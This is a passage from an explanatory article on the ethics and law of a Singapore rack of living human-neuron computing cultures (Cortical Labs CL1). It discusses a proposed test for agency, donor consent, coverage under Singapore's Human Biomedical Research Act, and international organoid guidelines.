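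Circuits that evaluate what happens to the tissue as good or bad would be a better reason for concern. Ishida and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to organoids that reproduce the brain's reward pathways, and cite a recent attempt to model pain pathways by joining several organoids. Cortical Labs is adding cell types to its cultures, and Zhou and colleagues mention neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, as a possible form of feedback. A culture with reward circuits and chemical feedback would be more like an animal learning from pleasure and pain. An ethics committee should review any plan to build one before the company goes ahead.

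### A test for agency

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) propose a way to rule systems out as agents. They consider several definitions of agency, including goal-directedness and independent action, without choosing one. They argue that behavior can mislead because two systems can act alike for very different reasons. Their test therefore examines how a system turns inputs into outputs, and whether that process changes.

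| Class | How the system responds | Simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reacts at once, with no memory | A simple thermostat |
| II | Remembers past inputs but follows a fixed rule | A memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current |
| III | Changes its own rule as a result of its activity | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

For the simplest Class III system, they write

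R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + noise

T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t))

Here I is the input, R is the response, T is the rule that connects them, and G is the process of adaptation. The second line separates Class III from Class II by making the next rule depend on the present rule and on how the system has just responded.

The researchers simulated the three devices with a smooth, repeating wave as input and plotted output against input. The thermostat's points fell on two straight lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which indicates memory. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted, which indicates that its rule was changing.

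They also fed in a wave that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second and measured how strongly each device responded in successive four-second windows. The adaptive memristor's response grew, while the ordinary one's settled at a constant level. This measure can't identify Class III by itself. The researchers put a simple electronic filter that weakens fast signals in Class II, and its response would also change as the wave sped up, though its rule never changes. They acknowledge that such a change may reveal either memory or adaptation.

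Living cultures would be harder to classify than simulated devices. Neurons age, and their fluid changes between feedings, so a culture's loop could shift for reasons unrelated to its own responses. To show that a culture belongs in Class III, researchers would have to compare similar cultures with different histories of activity. Kagan and colleagues tested no cultures. Zhou and colleagues describe their cultures as "third-order" systems based on their model's equations, not on these measurements.

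Passing the test wouldn't establish agency, because Class III includes recurrent neural networks, a common kind of AI program, and the adaptive memristor, which nobody would credit with goals of its own. The researchers therefore call the condition necessary but not sufficient for agency.

The test is even less informative about moral status. Kagan and colleagues hold that only conscious agency would confer it, and the test doesn't measure consciousness. Ishida and colleagues, by contrast, treat the capacity to suffer as enough. On that view, a system that could suffer but not act would matter morally, and a test for agency could miss it. Kagan is a lead author of both papers, so this seems to be as much an unresolved question within one group as a dispute between groups.

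Kagan is also Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer. Valentina Baccetti, who contributed equally to the agency paper, is an author of the company's navigation study. Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu work at the biomedical ethics center of the medical school that hosts the rack. Cortical Labs sells living neurons, so it has an interest in a test that could make them sound capable without giving the company any duties toward them. These ties don't make the mathematics wrong, and people who work with cultures know what can be measured, but researchers without ties to the partners should run the test on CL1 cultures.

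### What cell donors agree to

Cortical Labs makes its stem cells from donated blood. Consent forms for stem cell lines typically tell donors that laboratories may keep the line for many years, share it, study its genes and develop products from it. Ishida and colleagues distinguish specific consent, which covers a stated purpose, from broad consent, which covers many kinds of research within a general framework. A third model, dynamic consent, lets donors revise their choices as new uses appear.

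Broad consent to research doesn't clearly cover paid computing. A university might rent a CL1 to study how neurons learn, which is research, but a bank that rents one to screen payments is buying a service. A consent form that allowed any commercial use would probably cover the bank's use legally, but someone who gave blood for medical research ten years ago could hardly have foreseen that use and might object.

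A donor who understands what the cells are could still object to some uses of them. For example, a donor might welcome drug research but refuse military work, just as people object to some uses of their money. A culture shares its donor's genes but is far too simple to have the donor's memories or personality. Still, Ishida and colleagues cite research in which some people felt a special connection to organoids grown from their own cells.

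Donors usually get no share of the profits, and some forms explicitly rule out later claims. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a California court refused to recognize a patient's ownership of cells that researchers had turned into a patented line. The law may be changing. Doctors used Henrietta Lacks's cells without consent to create a famous cell line. Her family sued a company for unjust enrichment, meaning that it had profited unfairly at their expense, and the company settled. In 2024, a federal court refused to dismiss a similar suit against another company. These American cases don't bind courts in Singapore, but they show that cells collected long ago can still lead to lawsuits.

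Withdrawing consent also poses a practical problem, because stem cells multiply and one donor could supply every neuron in the rack. If that donor withdrew, the operator would have to replace all 20 cultures or keep using them against the donor's wishes. Ishida and colleagues do not settle how far a right to withdraw should extend once a laboratory has made a cell line.

NUS Medicine and DayOne haven't announced where the rack's stem cells came from or what the donors consented to. They could avoid much of this uncertainty by recruiting a few new donors with a consent form that specifies the use of their cells for computing, access by paying customers and any excluded uses. One donation can supply thousands of cultures, so this would cost very little compared with the machines.

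### What Singapore's law covers

Singapore's *Human Biomedical Research Act 2015* defines human biomedical research as research intended to study disease or injury, human performance, or the use of clinical procedures to improve people's appearance. The research must also involve an intervention on a person, or use biological material or health information that someone could trace to an individual. Some research counts whatever its purpose, such as working with human embryos or putting human neural cells into an animal. The definition doesn't mention putting such cells into a computer.

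Applied to work that the rack might do, the definition gives uneven results:

| Work | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Testing a treatment on neurons traceable to a patient | Yes |
| The same test on neurons nobody can trace | Probably not |
| Studying how cultures learn to navigate a grid | Probably not, because the purpose is different |
| Screening payments for a bank | No, because this isn't research |
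| Putting the same neurons into a mouse for research | Yes |

Whether cells are traceable depends partly on record keeping. Under the Act, material is identifiable if an institution can link it to a person using other information it has or is likely to obtain. A laboratory that keeps a code connecting a stem cell line to its donor may therefore be using identifiable material, even if the flask has no name on it. *A New Framework for Self-Regulation* (2016), a law journal article, describes the Act's potential coverage as wide, which is true of medical research but much less so of computing.

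The Act also regulates human tissue. Conventus Law (2015) explains that the bill banned commercial trade in tissue but exempted tissue whose function, structure and biology have changed substantially through processing, which companies may use commercially. Turning a blood cell into a stem cell and then into a neuron changes all three substantially, so the ban probably doesn't prevent anyone from selling or renting CL1 cultures.

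Astrocytes are a harder case because, in some of the navigation study's cultures, these supporting cells came directly from human tissue and so had changed much less. A rack with such cells might legally count as containing human tissue. Patani's group can make supporting cells from stem cells, which would probably avoid the problem.

The law is clearest when the donor gives blood. The Act, as published by Singapore Statutes Online, requires written, witnessed consent after someone has explained the required information, which for human biomedical research includes the purpose. Donors are therefore best protected at this stage, and their protection may become much weaker once the cells are neurons, which is when commercial use begins.

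The Bioethics Advisory Committee, which advises Singapore's government, recommends in *Neuroscience Research* (2021) treating research with brain organoids, a form of lab-grown brain tissue, like research with human brain tissue. The committee also acknowledges that organoid research may fall outside existing frameworks for biomedical research. The report's summary presents organoids as models for studying the brain and its disorders, not as parts of computers.

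This leaves several gaps for the rack. The recommendation covers organoids but not flat cultures. Ishida and colleagues place the two on a spectrum, so reviewing only one would make little sense. It also covers research but not services for customers, and it is advice rather than legislation. Even if the partners followed it in full, the rules for brain tissue would still depend on the Act and its medical definition of research.

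### International guidelines and the promised frameworks

Many laboratories follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which aren't law. The 2021 edition reported no biological evidence of consciousness or pain perception in brain organoids, and it generally required no specialized ethics review of organoid research beyond a laboratory's ordinary checks. It asked researchers to watch for new issues as organoids mature or are joined together. The guidelines cover research and medical treatment, not renting out neurons as computers. Growing a CL1 culture could therefore count as routine laboratory work under them, regardless of how a customer later used it.

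Ishida and colleagues also largely leave out computing. They say they wanted to establish basic principles first, and they expect later work to cover systems that join neurons to computers. Starting with principles is reasonable for ethicists, but the partners already have 20 such systems in a rack.

China has gone further on organoids, issuing in April 2025 what Ishida and colleagues describe as the first national framework specifically for them. It requires real-time monitoring of electrical activity, limits the organoids' complexity and puts neurobiologists on the committees that review the research. Monitoring a CL1 would be easy because it already records from its electrodes continuously. Deciding which pattern should make an operator stop would be much harder, since nobody knows what consciousness would look like in such a recording. In Britain, discussions about national guidance were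 just beginning in July, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

In March 2026 DayOne said the Singapore partners would identify "governance, biosafety and compliance frameworks" suitable for Singapore, which Entrepreneur Asia Pacific described as work to do before a larger deployment. NUS Medicine mentioned no such framework in its August announcement, and as of early December the partners don't appear to have published one. They hadn't promised to publish one, however, and university committees may have reviewed the rack without announcing it.

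The lack of a public framework matters more if the machines leave the university. Scientists in a research institute work under ethics and biosafety committees experienced with human cells. Electricians and network technicians in a commercial data center would work around living cultures, and customers might run programs that no research committee had seen. The operator would need rules for handling spills, destroying old cultures and refusing jobs that donors had excluded. It would also have to decide who approves new cell types and forms of feedback.

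Chong said in August that the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application". Singapore's existing rules are less clear for commercial use than for research. DayOne has made the expansion to 1,000 units subject to regulatory approvals, but it hasn't named the regulator, and it isn't obvious which authority would be responsible for a computer that contains human neurons.
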